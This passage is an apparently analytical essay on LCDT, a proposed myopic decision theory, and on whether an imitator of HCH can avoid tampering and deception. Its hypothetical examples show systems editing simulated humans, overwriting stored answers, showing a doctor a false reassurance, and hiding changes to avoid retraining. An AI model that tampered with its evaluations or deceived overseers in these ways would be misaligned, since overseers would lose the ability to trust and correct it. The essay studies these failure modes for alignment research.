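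Yudkowsky's example was an AI that designs a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine whose effects unfold over hours and days. Such a design has to be far-sighted. He thought the work of solving the problem was far-sighted even if the system looked like a myopic HCH inside, just as it was far-sighted even though transistors contain no models of the future.

The commenter TekhneMakre summarised this as a conservation law, under which an AI whose plans succeed in bringing about specifically chosen distant effects must have reasoned about distant effects. Yudkowsky endorsed the summary. Another commenter supported it with the example of a trip to the shops. If either of two roads might be closed and you always want to arrive, your plan has to respond to the closure. A complicated plan that reliably succeeds has to respond to many such obstacles.

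Hubinger agreed with the law but didn't think it counted against his view, because his imitator would reason about the distant future only to match HCH's output. He added that the reasoning would come from the model's own optimisation process, not from "anything that would internally look like HCH in the slightest".

If Hubinger is right about that, the conservation law gives no reason to expect a separate simulated Hugh. The law requires that something in the system reason about the future, and the imitator itself could do that. But the law doesn't rule out a simulated Hugh either, and Hubinger describes how he hopes such an imitator would work.

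In the same discussion, Hubinger cited LCDT as proof that a system could "just" imitate HCH without creating other agents that act non-myopically. Collman asked whether Hubinger had found answers to the earlier objections, and still couldn't see how to build a simulator of HCH without agents in it. Hubinger didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because specifying what an agent is adds a lot of complexity.

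John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggested that Yudkowsky would see the far-sightedness as contained in HCH, which would then be either dangerous or, more likely, not capable enough. Hubinger tended to think HCH was safe but agreed it was probably too weak for a task like the nanosystem. He thought researchers could find more powerful targets that were still safe for a myopic system to pursue.

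A commenter called dxu questioned what imitation adds, arguing that an imitation of a far-sighted process good enough to keep its useful abilities would also keep its dangers. Hubinger agreed that safety depends on the process being imitated, and wanted an imitator only because HCH is too inefficient to run. The imitator therefore has to reach HCH's answers with far less computation than HCH would need, so it can't copy every Hugh in full. It could use methods without agents, but it could also use a few well-chosen models of Hugh that it reuses and adjusts.

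### A reasoner that makes plans but doesn't act on them

In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that a system able to simulate a human doing mathematics or means-end reasoning (working out which actions would achieve a goal) must have the ability to do those things somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter base what they call the Rational Subroutine Argument on this remark, and reply to it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The argument adds that the reasoner inside the imitator would probably discover that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals, and would therefore try to control them.

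One objection is that the argument treats two kinds of reasoning as one. An imitator has to reproduce human planning, which is usually decent but a bit lazy. It has no obvious use for a planner that would seize every available resource to make sure it achieves its goal.

Their more basic objection is that making a plan doesn't carry it out. A planning subroutine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a description of what those actions do. Suppose an imitator gives it the goal of manufacturing computers and a list of keystrokes that send emails and operate a bank account. The subroutine returns a sequence of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something actually sends the emails and moves the money. The need to imitate people is no reason to think anything inside the imitator would do that.

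If the available actions were changes to the computer's own memory, returning the plan would carry it out. Cohen and Hutter argue that an imitator wouldn't set up the planning problem with those actions, since the people it imitates don't plan by writing to its memory.

This is a good reply to the claim that a simulated planner would seize control. It doesn't support Hubinger's hope of simulating without agents, because it means conceding that the planner is there. Whether LCDT should tag the planner depends on whether the planner's outputs are an agent's choices, not on whether that agent is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter's opening argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a human. This applies less well to HCH, which is supposed to be far more capable than any one person.

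An older argument of Yudkowsky's concerns the imitator's own decisions more directly. Good prediction sometimes requires choosing what to attend to and what to think about. Some part of the predictor has to make those choices with accuracy as its goal, and Yudkowsky feared that this part would take over outside resources to predict more accurately.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this "attention director" would probably use a much simpler model of its situation. Its choices have no visible effect outside the computer before the computation ends, and its job is over once the prediction is made. A model in which its actions affect only the computation therefore fits everything it has observed. Adding effects on the rest of the Earth would make the model more complex to account for something the attention director has never seen. It may know a great deal about the outside world, since it needs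 that knowledge to predict people, but it has no reason to model its actions as changing that world.

The attention director decides what to compute and how much effort to spend on each part, which is much the same job that Hubinger wanted LCDT to make safe. If Cohen and Hutter are right, it has no reason to try to affect anything outside the computer. But it still acts on everything inside the computation, including any working model of a person that the imitator is running.

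## If simulated agents count, the imitator cannot steer its own simulation

If the designers tag every simulated human as an agent, the imitator loses its motive for tampering with them, but Collman argued that the tags would also stop it from running its simulation well.

Collman assumed for the sake of argument that HCH is aligned and that the imitator starts with an accurate specification of it. The imitator can't run every Hugh in full, so it has to adjust the simulation as it runs, for example by giving one simulated Hugh more memory or stopping another who is making no progress. Collman thought LCDT needed to help with these adjustments, and he couldn't see how it would.

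### How the cuts distort the imitator's estimates

Collman's argument, in the comments under *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, runs roughly as follows:

1. A simulation of HCH that is accurate enough to be useful will contain parts that count as agents.
2. An adjustment to the simulation usually changes the output partly by changing what these simulated agents do, and partly by other routes.
3. At decision time, LCDT cuts the arrows into the simulated agents and fills in their choices from the imitator's prior over its own adjustments.
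4. The imitator therefore counts only those effects of an adjustment that bypass the simulated agents.
5. Its estimate of what the adjustment will achieve is usually wrong, so it can't choose adjustments well.

This allows for Hubinger's point that an LCDT agent can still influence nodes downstream of other agents. The imitator's decision takes into account only some of an adjustment's effects, and those can be a poor guide to the overall effect. Suppose the imitator can move some memory from a simulated Hugh to a program that corrects his spelling. Better spelling raises the chance of matching HCH's answer by two percentage points, but Hugh now forgets half the problem, which lowers the chance by thirty. LCDT counts only the two-point gain, so the imitator makes the change.

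If an adjustment works only through simulated agents, the imitator calculates no benefit from making it. This conflicts with Shimi's reply to a commenter who doubted that LCDT agents could think a problem through in stages. Shimi said they could when simulating other systems, such as HCH, and should be very capable at it. But if the stages consist of adjusting simulated people, LCDT also cuts the causal links from the imitator's decision to those people.

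### A choice between two simulations

Collman didn't work through a full numerical case. The following example is hypothetical and uses invented numbers.

An imitator gets one point if its output matches HCH's answer. Before it starts, it has to pick one of two simulations. The coarse simulation matches HCH with probability 0.6 and carries no penalty. The fine one matches with probability 0.95, but the imitator loses 0.1 points for the computing time. In both, a simulated human produces the answer, and a fixed mechanism that makes no choices copies it to the output.

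CDT scores the coarse simulation at 0.6 and the fine one at 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. An imitator using CDT therefore picks the fine simulation and gets 0.85 points on average.

Now suppose the simulated human's answer has a tag. LCDT cuts the arrow from the choice of simulation to that answer. With an even prior over the two simulations, it fixes the chance of a match at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.775, whichever the imitator picks. LCDT therefore scores the coarse simulation at 0.775 and the fine one at 0.775 − 0.1 = 0.675. It picks the coarse simulation, which actually scores 0.6.

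Changing the prior doesn't help. If p is the prior probability of picking the fine simulation, the chance of a match in the edited diagram is

M = 0.6 × (1 − p) + 0.95 × p = 0.6 + 0.35p

The coarse simulation scores M and the fine one scores M − 0.1. The difference is always 0.1 in favour of the coarse simulation.

| Decision rule and prior | Score for coarse | Score for fine | Choice | Real average result |
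|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.6 | 0.85 | Fine | 0.85 |
| LCDT, even prior | 0.775 | 0.675 | Coarse | 0.6 |
| LCDT, certain it will pick coarse | 0.6 | 0.5 | Coarse | 0.6 |
| LCDT, certain it will pick fine | 0.95 | 0.85 | Coarse | 0.6 |

Better self-knowledge doesn't solve the problem. An imitator that is certain it will pick the coarse simulation is right about that, and right that it will get 0.6. Its mistake is to score the fine simulation, which it rejects, at 0.5, when choosing it would actually yield 0.85.

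A CDT agent would sacrifice up to 0.35 points to use the fine simulation. An LCDT agent would choose the coarse one to save even a thousandth of a point. If a third simulation matched HCH only one time in twenty but saved 0.01 points compared with the coarse one, the LCDT agent would choose that instead, because it assumes the simulated human will answer just as well.

The losses grow when answers depend on other answers, as they do in HCH. Suppose Hugh needs three smaller results to prove his conjecture, and the simulation has to get all three right. If the errors are independent, coarse simulations have about a 22 per cent chance of doing so (0.6³), and fine ones about 86 per cent (0.95³). If each of the three results depends in turn on three more, the chance of getting those nine right is about 1 per cent for coarse simulations and 63 per cent for fine ones.

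The cuts can also affect choices about parts of the computation that contain no agents. Suppose the imitator can run an ordinary program that corrects half of the simulated human's errors, but running it deducts 0.1 points from the imitator's score. With the coarse simulation, the human is wrong 40 per cent of the time, so the program's corrections would add 0.2 points. But the imitator takes the error rate from the edited diagram. If its prior puts 60 per cent on the fine simulation, it expects the human to be wrong only 19 per cent of the time. It then expects the corrections to add 0.095 points, which is less than the deduction, so it doesn't run the program. With an even prior, it expects them to add 0.1125 points, so it does. The prior therefore affects whether the imitator runs the program, although it made no difference to the choice of simulation.

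Shimi's suggestion of measuring the model's quality directly works in this example. If the designers give the imitator 0.2 points for using the fine simulation, however well it performs, the fine simulation scores 0.875 with an even prior and beats the coarse one. But the designers have to know beforehand that the fine simulation is better. A simulation of HCH involves a huge number of adjustments, so they would need a general measure of quality, such as the amount of detail. The imitator would then add detail whether or not it made the answers more accurate.

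The designers could also fix every setting in advance or leave the settings to training. The imitator would then decide little except whether to copy out the result, as in Collman's wrapper.

### The burnt kite

The edited diagram in the example misrepresents the effect of choosing a simulation, but it is internally consistent. Collman argued that LCDT will often leave an agent with beliefs that can't all be true.

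He imagined an LCDT agent next to a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the lovely weather or burn the kite. The person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. If the agent burns the kite, it takes away two of the person's three options.

Suppose the agent's prior probability that it will burn the kite is 10 per cent. It then gives a 90 per cent probability to the person having all three options, and LCDT doesn't let its choice change that figure. If a person with a kite flies it eight times in nine, the agent expects kite-flying with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 80 per cent, even when it considers burning the kite. In that case it also expects the kite to burn, because no agent lies between the flame and the kite. In Collman's illustration, the agent is 99 per cent certain that the kite no longer exists and 80 per cent certain that the person is still flying it.

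Collman contrasted this with the milder error of assuming that other people will ignore what the agent does. An agent can assume that without contradiction, because it only requires other people to think strangely, but it can't consistently assume that someone has options they don't have. He thought the problem was very general, because almost any action slightly changes what somebody can do later. An agent that believes it influences no other agents must then either believe that it influences nothing or hold contradictory beliefs.

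Holtman agreed that the edited model would be weird but didn't think it would break down. A causal model calculates each node from the nodes that lead to it, so it always produces a score. He pictured a person miming flying a kite, who makes the right steering movements and may even hold a string, but with no kite on the end of it.

Holtman worried that a bad model would lead to bad decisions. For example, if part of the model has learned how people move when they fly kites, it may produce nonsense for a person flying a kite that doesn't exist, because training included no such case. Holtman still thought some deliberate errors were worthwhile if they removed a dangerous incentive and left the agent good at its job. Collman accepted that the edited model is internally coherent. By "incoherent" he meant that it doesn't clearly correspond to any set of possible real worlds, and he shared Holtman's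 worry about bad decisions.

Another commenter compared the agent's position to the smoking lesion, a standard puzzle in decision theory in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. A smoker who follows CDT may expect to get cancer but doesn't count that as a reason to stop, because stopping wouldn't prevent it. Similarly, an LCDT agent might expect that nobody will fly the kite after it burns, without treating this as a result of burning it. These expectations are sensible, but the agent can't use them to choose, because its scores still come from the edited diagram.

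Those scores also depend on how someone draws the original diagram. Collman compared one diagram in which the kite exists if and only if the agent didn't burn it with another in which the kite exists if and only if the person could fly it. The two conditions are equivalent in the real world, but not after the cuts. Suppose the agent gets a point if the kite is gone. With the first diagram, the agent burns the kite. With the second, burning it gains the agent nothing, because the kite's existence depends on the person's options, which LCDT has already fixed.

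Collman suggested avoiding this by always drawing causal effects through agents where there is a choice. Designers would place a node for the person's future options directly after the agent's action, tag it, and derive the rest of the model from it. The contradiction disappears, but the agent now predicts that its attempt to burn the kite will fail. Since most actions affect somebody's options, the agent would predict that its actions do almost nothing. Collman wasn't sure the method would work and worried that it would be too limiting if it did.

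### Hubinger's defence, applied to simulated people

Hubinger was fairly willing to accept the incoherence and asked what harm it would do. He pointed out that the incoherence exists only at decision time, so the agent can keep learning from an accurate model. He also thought an LCDT agent could still simulate HCH perfectly well without being deceptive. Shimi added that simulating HCH doesn't require changing what any human can do, which he considered the crux of the disagreement. Collman replied that the imitator will change people's options at least slightly, whether or not its task requires it.

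Hubinger has the stronger argument when it comes to people outside the computer, because a false belief about what a passer-by will be able to do next week does not affect how well the imitator matches HCH.

The defence is much weaker for people inside the simulation, because an imitator that runs a simulated Hugh is constantly deciding what he can do. Suppose it can save a little memory by leaving a book of mathematical tables out of his simulated room. Hugh would always use the book if he had it, and the imitator's prior gives an 80 per cent chance that the book is included. When the imitator considers leaving it out, the edited model contains an empty shelf and an 80 per cent chance that Hugh copies the right figure from the book. Like Holtman's mime, he acts as if the missing object were there, but here the imitator's score depends on what he reads from the imaginary page. The imitator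 leaves the book out to save memory, and the simulated Hugh has to guess the figure.

Collman had made the same point more abstractly. An adjustment might make a result 99 per cent likely by a route with no agents, while the imitator assumed the equivalent of 50 per cent by a route through a simulated agent. He didn't see how the imitator could adjust its simulation efficiently on that basis.

Learning from an accurate model doesn't help here. In the example with two simulations, the imitator already knows that the fine one matches HCH 95 per cent of the time and the coarse one 60 per cent. It makes the wrong choice because it can't use those figures under LCDT. Hubinger separates learning from deciding, which keeps the edits out of what the imitator learns, but picking a simulation is a decision, so the imitator has to make it with the edited model.

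Two different diagrams could describe the same computer, and the choice between them matters inside the simulation too. If the designers draw an arrow from the level of detail straight to the chance of a match, an LCDT agent picks the fine simulation. If they draw it through the simulated human's answer, the agent picks the coarse one.

A defender of LCDT could reply that this makes the imitator incompetent but not deceptive. It has no motive to hide its poor choices, and it would pick the coarse simulation in training as well, where developers might notice. This is a fair point, and an openly bad imitator is much less dangerous than a deceptive one. But people want HCH's help with questions they can't answer themselves, so developers may often be unable to tell a faithful answer from a poor one. Hubinger's case for expecting the imitator to be aligned also assumes that it reproduces HCH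 reasonably well, which it may not do if it keeps choosing the simulation that takes the least computation.

Collman found it more plausible that LCDT could simulate HCH than that it could act usefully in the world, but he doubted both. In November 2021 he wrote that LCDT removes the incentives Hubinger wanted gone, but that he expected it "to be too broken to do anything useful". That seems right for an imitator that has to steer simulated people, but it is too strong in general, because LCDT can still choose sensibly between methods that involve no agents, such as two statistical formulas fitted to Hugh's past answers.

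### Agents that arise as side effects

Even if an LCDT imitator aims to use only non-agentic methods, as Hubinger expected, it might create agents by accident. Collman thought this was plausible if the imitator adjusts many parts of its simulation together, and an adjustment that makes most of them more useful occasionally turns one into an agent. Suppose the imitator has a thousand routines that predict small pieces of Hugh's behaviour, none of which is an agent. It upgrades them all so that each keeps notes and tries out several answers before choosing one. Most become more accurate, but each has a one in a thousand chance of becoming an agent with its own goal. If these chances are independent, the probability of getting at least one agent is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent.

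LCDT might even make such accidents more likely. Because the imitator calculates no benefit from improving simulated agents, it optimizes only non-agents to do the agents' work. But it is imitating a group of people who reason and plan, so the most accurate non-agents may well be ones that come close to reasoning and planning themselves.

An agent that arises this way need not follow LCDT, and the argument that the imitator has no motive to deceive doesn't apply to it. Collman feared more generally that LCDT would move problems such as deception into the simulation without solving them. A later critic of LCDT considered letting the imitator search for useful algorithms while it runs, and listed as an open problem the risk that it would find algorithms with goals of their own. The critic also considered restricting the search to algorithms that follow LCDT, but didn't expect that to work.

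Simulated agents also raise an ethical concern. Holtman wondered whether the simulated humans in HCH might realise where they were and want revenge on the people who had put them there. The later critic thought LCDT would probably prevent an imitator from mistreating minds inside its own computation, presumably because the imitator would avoid creating them. That reasoning applies only to minds the imitator would have to create on purpose, not to ones that arise by accident.

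The possibility of side-effect agents causes difficulties even before any exist. To decide whether to upgrade its routines, the imitator needs a diagram in which each routine is either tagged as an agent or not. LCDT's definition doesn't cover a routine that will probably be a formula but might turn out to be an agent. If the slightest chance of agency is enough for a tag, the imitator can't account for the benefit of upgrading any of the thousand routines, so simulating by non-agentic means becomes as hard to steer as simulating people. If a tag requires near-certainty, the routine that does become an agent has no tag, and the imitator can manipulate it. Collman expected most imitators to give a significant probability to creating agents, so this difficulty would come up often.

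Designers might penalise the imitator for creating side-effect agents. Collman doubted that this could be combined with LCDT, because a system that is completely indifferent to its influence on something seems unable to reliably avoid creating it. Suppose the imitator loses 100 points for each agent that arises in its computation. The upgrade creates one agent on average, and leaving the routines alone creates none. Collman assumed that an LCDT agent would also believe it couldn't change the probability that an agent exists. With an even prior, the imitator therefore expects half an agent, and a loss of 50 points, whichever option it chooses. The penalty has no effect on the choice, so the imitator makes the upgrade if it can see any gain in accuracy.

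The definition of LCDT doesn't require that assumption. It cuts arrows into agents' decisions, and designers could represent an agent's existence by a separate, untagged node. The imitator would then expect to lose 100 points by upgrading and would leave the routines alone. Collman's incompatibility therefore depends on complete indifference, since an imitator could be indifferent to what agents do and still care whether they exist. But it would then have a reason to delete any agents that had already arisen, including simulated humans it needed for an accurate answer. If the designers failed to limit the penalty to the imitator's own computation, it would have the same reason to get rid of real people.

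## If simulated agents do not count, tampering and hidden influence return

Designers could avoid the losses from tagging by leaving simulated humans untagged. LCDT would then cut no arrows into them, so the imitator would count all the effects of an adjustment, as CDT does. In the example with two simulations, it would pick the fine one. But it could also influence the simulated humans in any other way that raised its score, including ways that made them less like the people in HCH.

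### Making a simulated human easier to match

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* shows how much an agent can gain by tampering, using a problem called Argmax HCH with self-modification. The agent can alter its modelled humans before it answers, and it gets a point if its answer matches the model's.

Suppose the model outputs a with probability 0.25 and b with probability 0.75. Without editing the model, an agent does best by answering b, which matches 75 per cent of the time. If the agent first edits the model to output b every time, its answer always matches. A CDT agent therefore makes the edit, and would give up to 0.25 points to do so. The edited model is useless as a guide to HCH in the quarter of cases where the original would have output a.

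An LCDT agent makes the same edit if the simulated humans are not tagged. Its own later answer is still tagged, but the agent already expects to answer b, so the edit raises its expected score from 0.75 to 1.

If the simulated humans do have tags, LCDT cuts the arrow from the edit to the model's answer. Let e be the agent's prior probability of making the edit. In the edited diagram, the model says b with probability

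0.75 × (1 − e) + 1 × e = 0.75 + 0.25e

This figure is the same whether or not the agent makes the edit, so the agent gains nothing by tampering, and even the slightest penalty is enough to stop it. The protection is easily lost if designers relax the cut. Shimi and Hubinger considered a softer rule, LCDT[N], which cuts the agent's influence only after it has passed through N other decisions. Even with N = 1, the agent modifies itself in every test problem that allows it, except Imitation.

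The agent gains from tampering in this problem because it gets its point for matching its own model. Tampering would be less attractive if the point depended on matching what HCH would really say. Suppose HCH would say b to three questions in four, and the imitator can leave a simulated human alone, repair a gap in his memory, or freeze him so that he always says b. With or without the repair, he also says b to three questions in four. If the designers score the imitator against the simulated human, it has to commit to b before he answers. If they score it against HCH, a fixed mechanism passes on whatever the simulated human says.

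| What the imitator does | Chance of matching the simulated human | Chance of matching HCH |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves him alone | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Repairs his memory | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Freezes him on b | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A CDT imitator freezes the simulated human under the first measure and repairs him under the second. If he has a tag and the imitator's prior is even over the three options, LCDT scores every option at about 0.83 under either measure, so it gives the imitator no reason to freeze or repair him. Both changes work by altering the same node, his answer, so one cut removes the benefit of both. LCDT can't block corruption while allowing improvement, because the cut depends on which node an action affects, regardless of whether the effect is good.

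The table also suggests a way to do without tags. If the designers could score the imitator against HCH itself, it would benefit from an accurate simulation and gain nothing from a frozen one. But nobody can run HCH to get the figures in the last column. The imitator has to estimate them from some specification of HCH, and if it can alter that specification, it can freeze the specification instead.

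Training might not produce the right goal either. In the discussion of *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger agreed that simply training a system to imitate HCH would most likely make it "proxy-aligned", meaning that its goal would differ from the intended one but correlate with it during training. Matching its own model of HCH is a plausible proxy, since a system that can't yet edit that model would behave the same way with either goal.

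### A test that lets real people through

If a test for agents determines the tags, simulated humans stay untagged only if they fail the test. A simulated Hugh would have to fail it even though he answers as the real Hugh would. Collman wrote that if an arbitrarily accurate simulation of HCH doesn't qualify as agentic, "then your test-for-agents can't be sufficiently inclusive". Whatever feature excludes the simulated Hugh may also exclude the real one.

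One obvious way this could happen is if the causal model is too fine-grained. As Collman pointed out, it could split the real Hugh, like the simulated one, into parts too small to choose anything, such as neurons. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that all of LCDT's guarantees would then disappear, and that the agent "would be fine with being deceptive".

Suppose the system that can put messages on a doctor's screen earns a point when she prescribes a certain drug. The chance that she prescribes it is 30 per cent after an accurate warning and 70 per cent after a false reassurance. If the causal model contains one tagged node for her decision, LCDT treats the chance as the same for both messages. If the model instead traces the message through her retina, her visual cortex and the nerves in her hand, no node on the path is tagged, so LCDT cuts no links and the system shows the false reassurance.

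One commenter imagined an agent reasoning that it could never influence any agent, but that it had found some inputs to "deterministic biological neural nets" that would produce what it wanted. The commenter also imagined an agent that couldn't influence its future self but could change a few logic gates in a processor, which would undo the tags on its own later decisions.

Shimi replied that the model should detect when it is splitting an agent into parts, and should still treat the whole agent as beyond its influence. He presented this as something researchers still had to achieve.

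Designers could avoid a loose test by assigning tags according to location. Anything running inside the imitator's own computation would have no tag, however much like an agent it was, and an ordinary strict test would apply to everything outside. The real doctor would keep her tag and the simulated Hugh would lose his. The designers would need an exception for the imitator's own later decisions, which also run on its computer. More seriously, the rule would let the imitator run any planner it found useful, including a dishonest one.

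### Deception inside the simulation

LCDT removes the imitator's own motive to deceive, but the agents it simulates don't follow LCDT. If they aren't tagged as agents, the imitator runs whichever process best matches its target.

Suppose the imitator finds two programs that each predict Hugh's answers correctly 95 per cent of the time. One works out what Hugh would think, while the other has a goal of its own and predicts Hugh honestly for as long as it must to stay in use. Both have scored the same on every question so far, so the imitator has no basis for choosing the first. If it uses the second, it may one day pass on an answer that serves that program's goal. The imitator would not intend to deceive anyone, but the effect on the person reading the answer would be the same as if it did.

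This is what Collman meant when he suggested that LCDT moves deception into the simulation. He couldn't see why a harmless simulation should be easier to find than a harmless agent, except that attacks through side channels, which are unintended physical effects of a computation, might be harder for a simulation.

In the November 2021 debate, dxu, arguing on Yudkowsky's behalf, compared Hubinger's proposals to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible part harder to spot but doesn't remove it. Hubinger's answer was "to not imitate something that would be deceptive".

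Choosing the target carefully prevents lies that HCH would tell, but not lies from a planner that the imitator found while searching for an efficient way to predict HCH, because that planner isn't part of the target.

Another participant argued that an imitator good enough to predict far-sighted people must be able to pursue distant goals itself, and would by default come to have some. Hubinger agreed that this would happen by default but said it was not inevitable. He was describing a kind of system that researchers should aim for, and left how to train one to later steps of his plan. His answer therefore offers little reassurance about an imitator that searches for useful planners while it runs.

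Cohen and Hutter give some support to Collman's remark about side channels. Their attention director has no reason to try to affect the outside world, and they add that engineers build computers so that accidental leaks are very unlikely. Their reasoning is less convincing for a simulated Hugh, who thinks of himself as a person whose answers other people will read. He doesn't need a side channel, because the imitator is meant to output what he says.

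Cohen and Hutter also discuss a 2016 argument by Christiano in which the schemers are part of the predictor's explanation of its data. A good predictor considers many possible explanations, including that intelligent beings somewhere are producing the data on purpose, in the hope that a predictor will simulate them. These beings could supply correct predictions for years and then a wrong one, timed to serve their interests. Christiano thought it possible but unlikely that the argument is correct for the AI systems people will actually build.

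Cohen and Hutter reply that these beings would have to choose at random among worlds worth exploiting and happen to choose ours. A predictor could leave out the beings and assume that its data come from a world chosen in the same way. It should prefer that explanation, which is simpler and fits the data equally well. They add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives. The reply works because including the beings doesn't improve the predictions. An imitator of HCH can't discard simulated people so easily, since a person produced the answers it learned from, and modelling that person may be the best way to predict more of them.

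*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed recent case that a predictor can model deceptive agents without becoming one. Its predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. It can forecast other agents' plans and lies, as well as the effects of its own answers. It is "disinterested" because training never selects a predictor based on what happens after anyone uses its predictions.

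They also want to change the training data, because they worry that a model trained to continue human text will pick up human drives. They would record most texts as claims by somebody, with a source and a date. A sentence such as "I must not let them switch me off" would then be evidence about whoever wrote it, and the predictor would have to explain the sentence rather than continue it.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such patterns are rare among the predictors training might start from, and that nothing in training directly rewards them. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse. They also give only requirements, not a finished method, for the step that converts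 raw text into labelled claims.

The approach answers part of Collman's worry, because a predictor that gains nothing from the effects of its answers has no evident reason to look for a schemer. It fits an imitator of HCH less well, because Bengio and colleagues treat people's words as claims to explain, while the imitator outputs exactly what a simulated person has decided to say.

Shimi argues that an imitator has no motive to hide how it works, but the agents it simulates might have one. Even if the imitator leaves its records open, a simulated Hugh who suspected that somebody was reading his notes could write them with that reader in mind.

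### Training that favours fewer tags

Even if the designers start with good tags, training may gradually remove them. In the example with two simulations, an LCDT imitator averages 0.6 points when the simulated human has a tag and 0.85 when he doesn't. If training rewards higher scores and also shapes the causal model, it will favour a model that describes him in parts too small for a tag, even if neither the imitator nor anyone else intends this.

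A later critic of LCDT raised the problem while considering a stricter rule that bars the agent from using its influence through anything that counts as an agent at any level of description. The critic suspected that this rule would push the system toward causal models with fewer agents, since those leave it more things to act through.

This pressure could affect real people too. Collman suggested that most of the work of modelling one person might go into a general model of people. If training changes that general model so that it describes simulated humans without tags, it may describe real humans the same way, even though nothing in training rewarded the system for influencing them.

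Some factors might lead a system to count its simulated agents as agents. HCH is naturally described as a group of people asking each other questions, and deep learning's bias towards simple functions, the starting point of *How complex are myopic imitators*, might preserve that description. Shimi and Hubinger also expected that large language models might tag agents by default, because so much human writing depends on the idea of an agent. However, a system could keep that concept but apply it to fewer things, so that it still predicts novels well while classing its own simulated humans as machinery.

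Even if designers fixed the tagging test in advance so that training couldn't change it, training could still find descriptions that the test misses. Suppose the test fails to tag one in every thousand descriptions of humans, and training tries a million such descriptions and keeps the ones that score best. About a thousand of them would have no tag, which would give them an advantage of up to 0.25 points. The test's errors would therefore be common among the descriptions that training keeps, even though they are rare overall.

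Shimi and Hubinger hoped that overseers might eventually inspect a trained system to see whether it decides by something like LCDT and whether its tagged causal model is acceptable. This inspection would directly check for missing tags, but they expected it to require a stronger version of LCDT in which the problem of tagging agents cleanly was already solved.

### Influence that goes around the tags

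In Collman's example of the rewired buttons, one kind of influence remains even with perfect tags, because LCDT cuts the agent's influence on the person but not on the wiring.

The same thing can happen inside an imitator. Suppose every simulated Hugh has a tag, and the Hugh at the top of the tree stores his answer in the computer's memory. The imitator gets a point for matching the stored answer. LCDT removes any reason to tamper with Hugh, but a piece of memory isn't an agent, so the imitator can overwrite his answer with b. Its chance of a match rises from 0.75 to 1, just as it did when the imitator edited an untagged model. More tags on Hugh won't prevent this, so the designers have to protect the stored answer or score the imitator against something it can't alter.

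Shimi's reply about the buttons applies here too. A developer who compared the stored answer with Hugh's answer would see the difference, and the imitator wouldn't have tried to hide it. Collman's point about cases developers fail to notice still applies, since someone has to think to compare the answers.

The reply also depends on the overseers having tags. If the causal model describes them as neurons, the agent can calculate that they will retrain it when they discover the rewiring and that hiding the wires will prevent this. In the gap that Collman found, the agent rewires the world around tagged overseers but does not try to conceal it. Missing tags are worse because they also give the agent a motive to deceive its overseers.

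Extending the cuts to everything downstream of an agent would stop the rewiring, but it would also cut the imitator off from its own score. The later critic considered requiring the agent to tell people when it had altered their surroundings, but worried that the agent would use these announcements to manipulate them.

### Tagging more, and relying on a good model of HCH

If missed tags are so dangerous, designers might prefer to tag too much. Shimi and Hubinger suggested teaching an LCDT agent to imitate people's readiness to see things as agents, since people tend to overdo it. Excess tags on the outside world do little harm to an imitator, which may believe that it can't influence a thermostat or a stock exchange and still match HCH just as well. But inside the simulation, a tag on an ordinary spelling program or a statistical formula keeps the imitator from seeing any benefit in improving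 it. The losses from tagging simulated humans then extend to the methods that were supposed to replace them.

Tagging at every level of description is a more precise remedy. The causal model would keep a node for the doctor's decision and a list of the neurons that make it up, and LCDT would cut every arrow that enters that group from outside. The agent would then gain nothing by changing the description. Shimi and Hubinger mention building LCDT on learned world models with several levels, which is the sort of structure this remedy would need.

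Someone would still have to decide where the group ends, since light, air and medicine all enter the doctor's body and affect her brain. The remedy also applies to simulated people. If every process that makes up the simulated Hugh belongs to a tagged group, LCDT cuts the arrows from the imitator's adjustments to all of them, and the imitator would again choose coarse simulations because they take less compute. Designers could exempt the imitator's own computation, but that would bring back tampering and hidden planners.

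Hubinger's broader answer was that the model of HCH doesn't have to be perfect. He claimed that if it lies within "some broad basin of attraction", an LCDT agent trying to imitate it will end up aligned. A basin of attraction is a range of starting points that all lead to the same end, so errors in the model should shrink over time.

For that to happen, something has to correct the errors. An imitator that tags its simulated humans calculates no gain from correcting the errors, and one that doesn't may freeze them instead. Learning could correct them, because it takes place with the causal links intact. The claim is therefore most plausible when learning makes nearly all the improvements to the model and the imitator itself decides very little, but Hubinger wanted the imitator to decide more.

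In any case, Yudkowsky doubted that errors would stay harmless. In the 2021 debate, the participants discussed using copies of a trustworthy person called Bob for enormous amounts of work. Yudkowsky objected that the copies would be imperfect, and that imperfect copies doing that much work would kill people. The ten-level version of HCH uses 1.1 billion person-days, so even one harmful answer every ten thousand person-days would add up to about 110,000 harmful answers. Most might never reach the top, but that would be hard to know in advance.

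Hubinger agreed that a model which merely behaves like Bob isn't safe to use this way, and probably isn't even safe to train. He wanted a model that tries to imitate what Bob and his helpers would say, without tampering or deception. LCDT was his evidence that such a system is possible, but it rules out motives to tamper or deceive only where the causal model has the right tags.

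## Whether tests for agenthood can classify a simulated human

The test problems in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* label the nodes that are agents' decisions. A working imitator would need a test to produce those labels, both for people in the outside world and for processes in its own computation. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests of agenthood, mostly for other purposes.

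Four cases help to compare them:

- a lookup table that lists Hugh's answer to every possible question
- a step-by-step simulation of Hugh thinking a question through
- a simulated HCH tree, in which many such Hughs consult one another
- the real Hugh, described neuron by neuron

The real Hugh is undisputedly an agent, and LCDT has to treat him as one however finely the causal model describes him. The correct classification of the other three is disputed, so they can show whether a test is consistent but not whether it is correct. LCDT also has to classify a simulated Hugh before he has done anything, because the imitator's choice of how to run him depends on whether he gets a tag.

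### Predicting a system from its reasons

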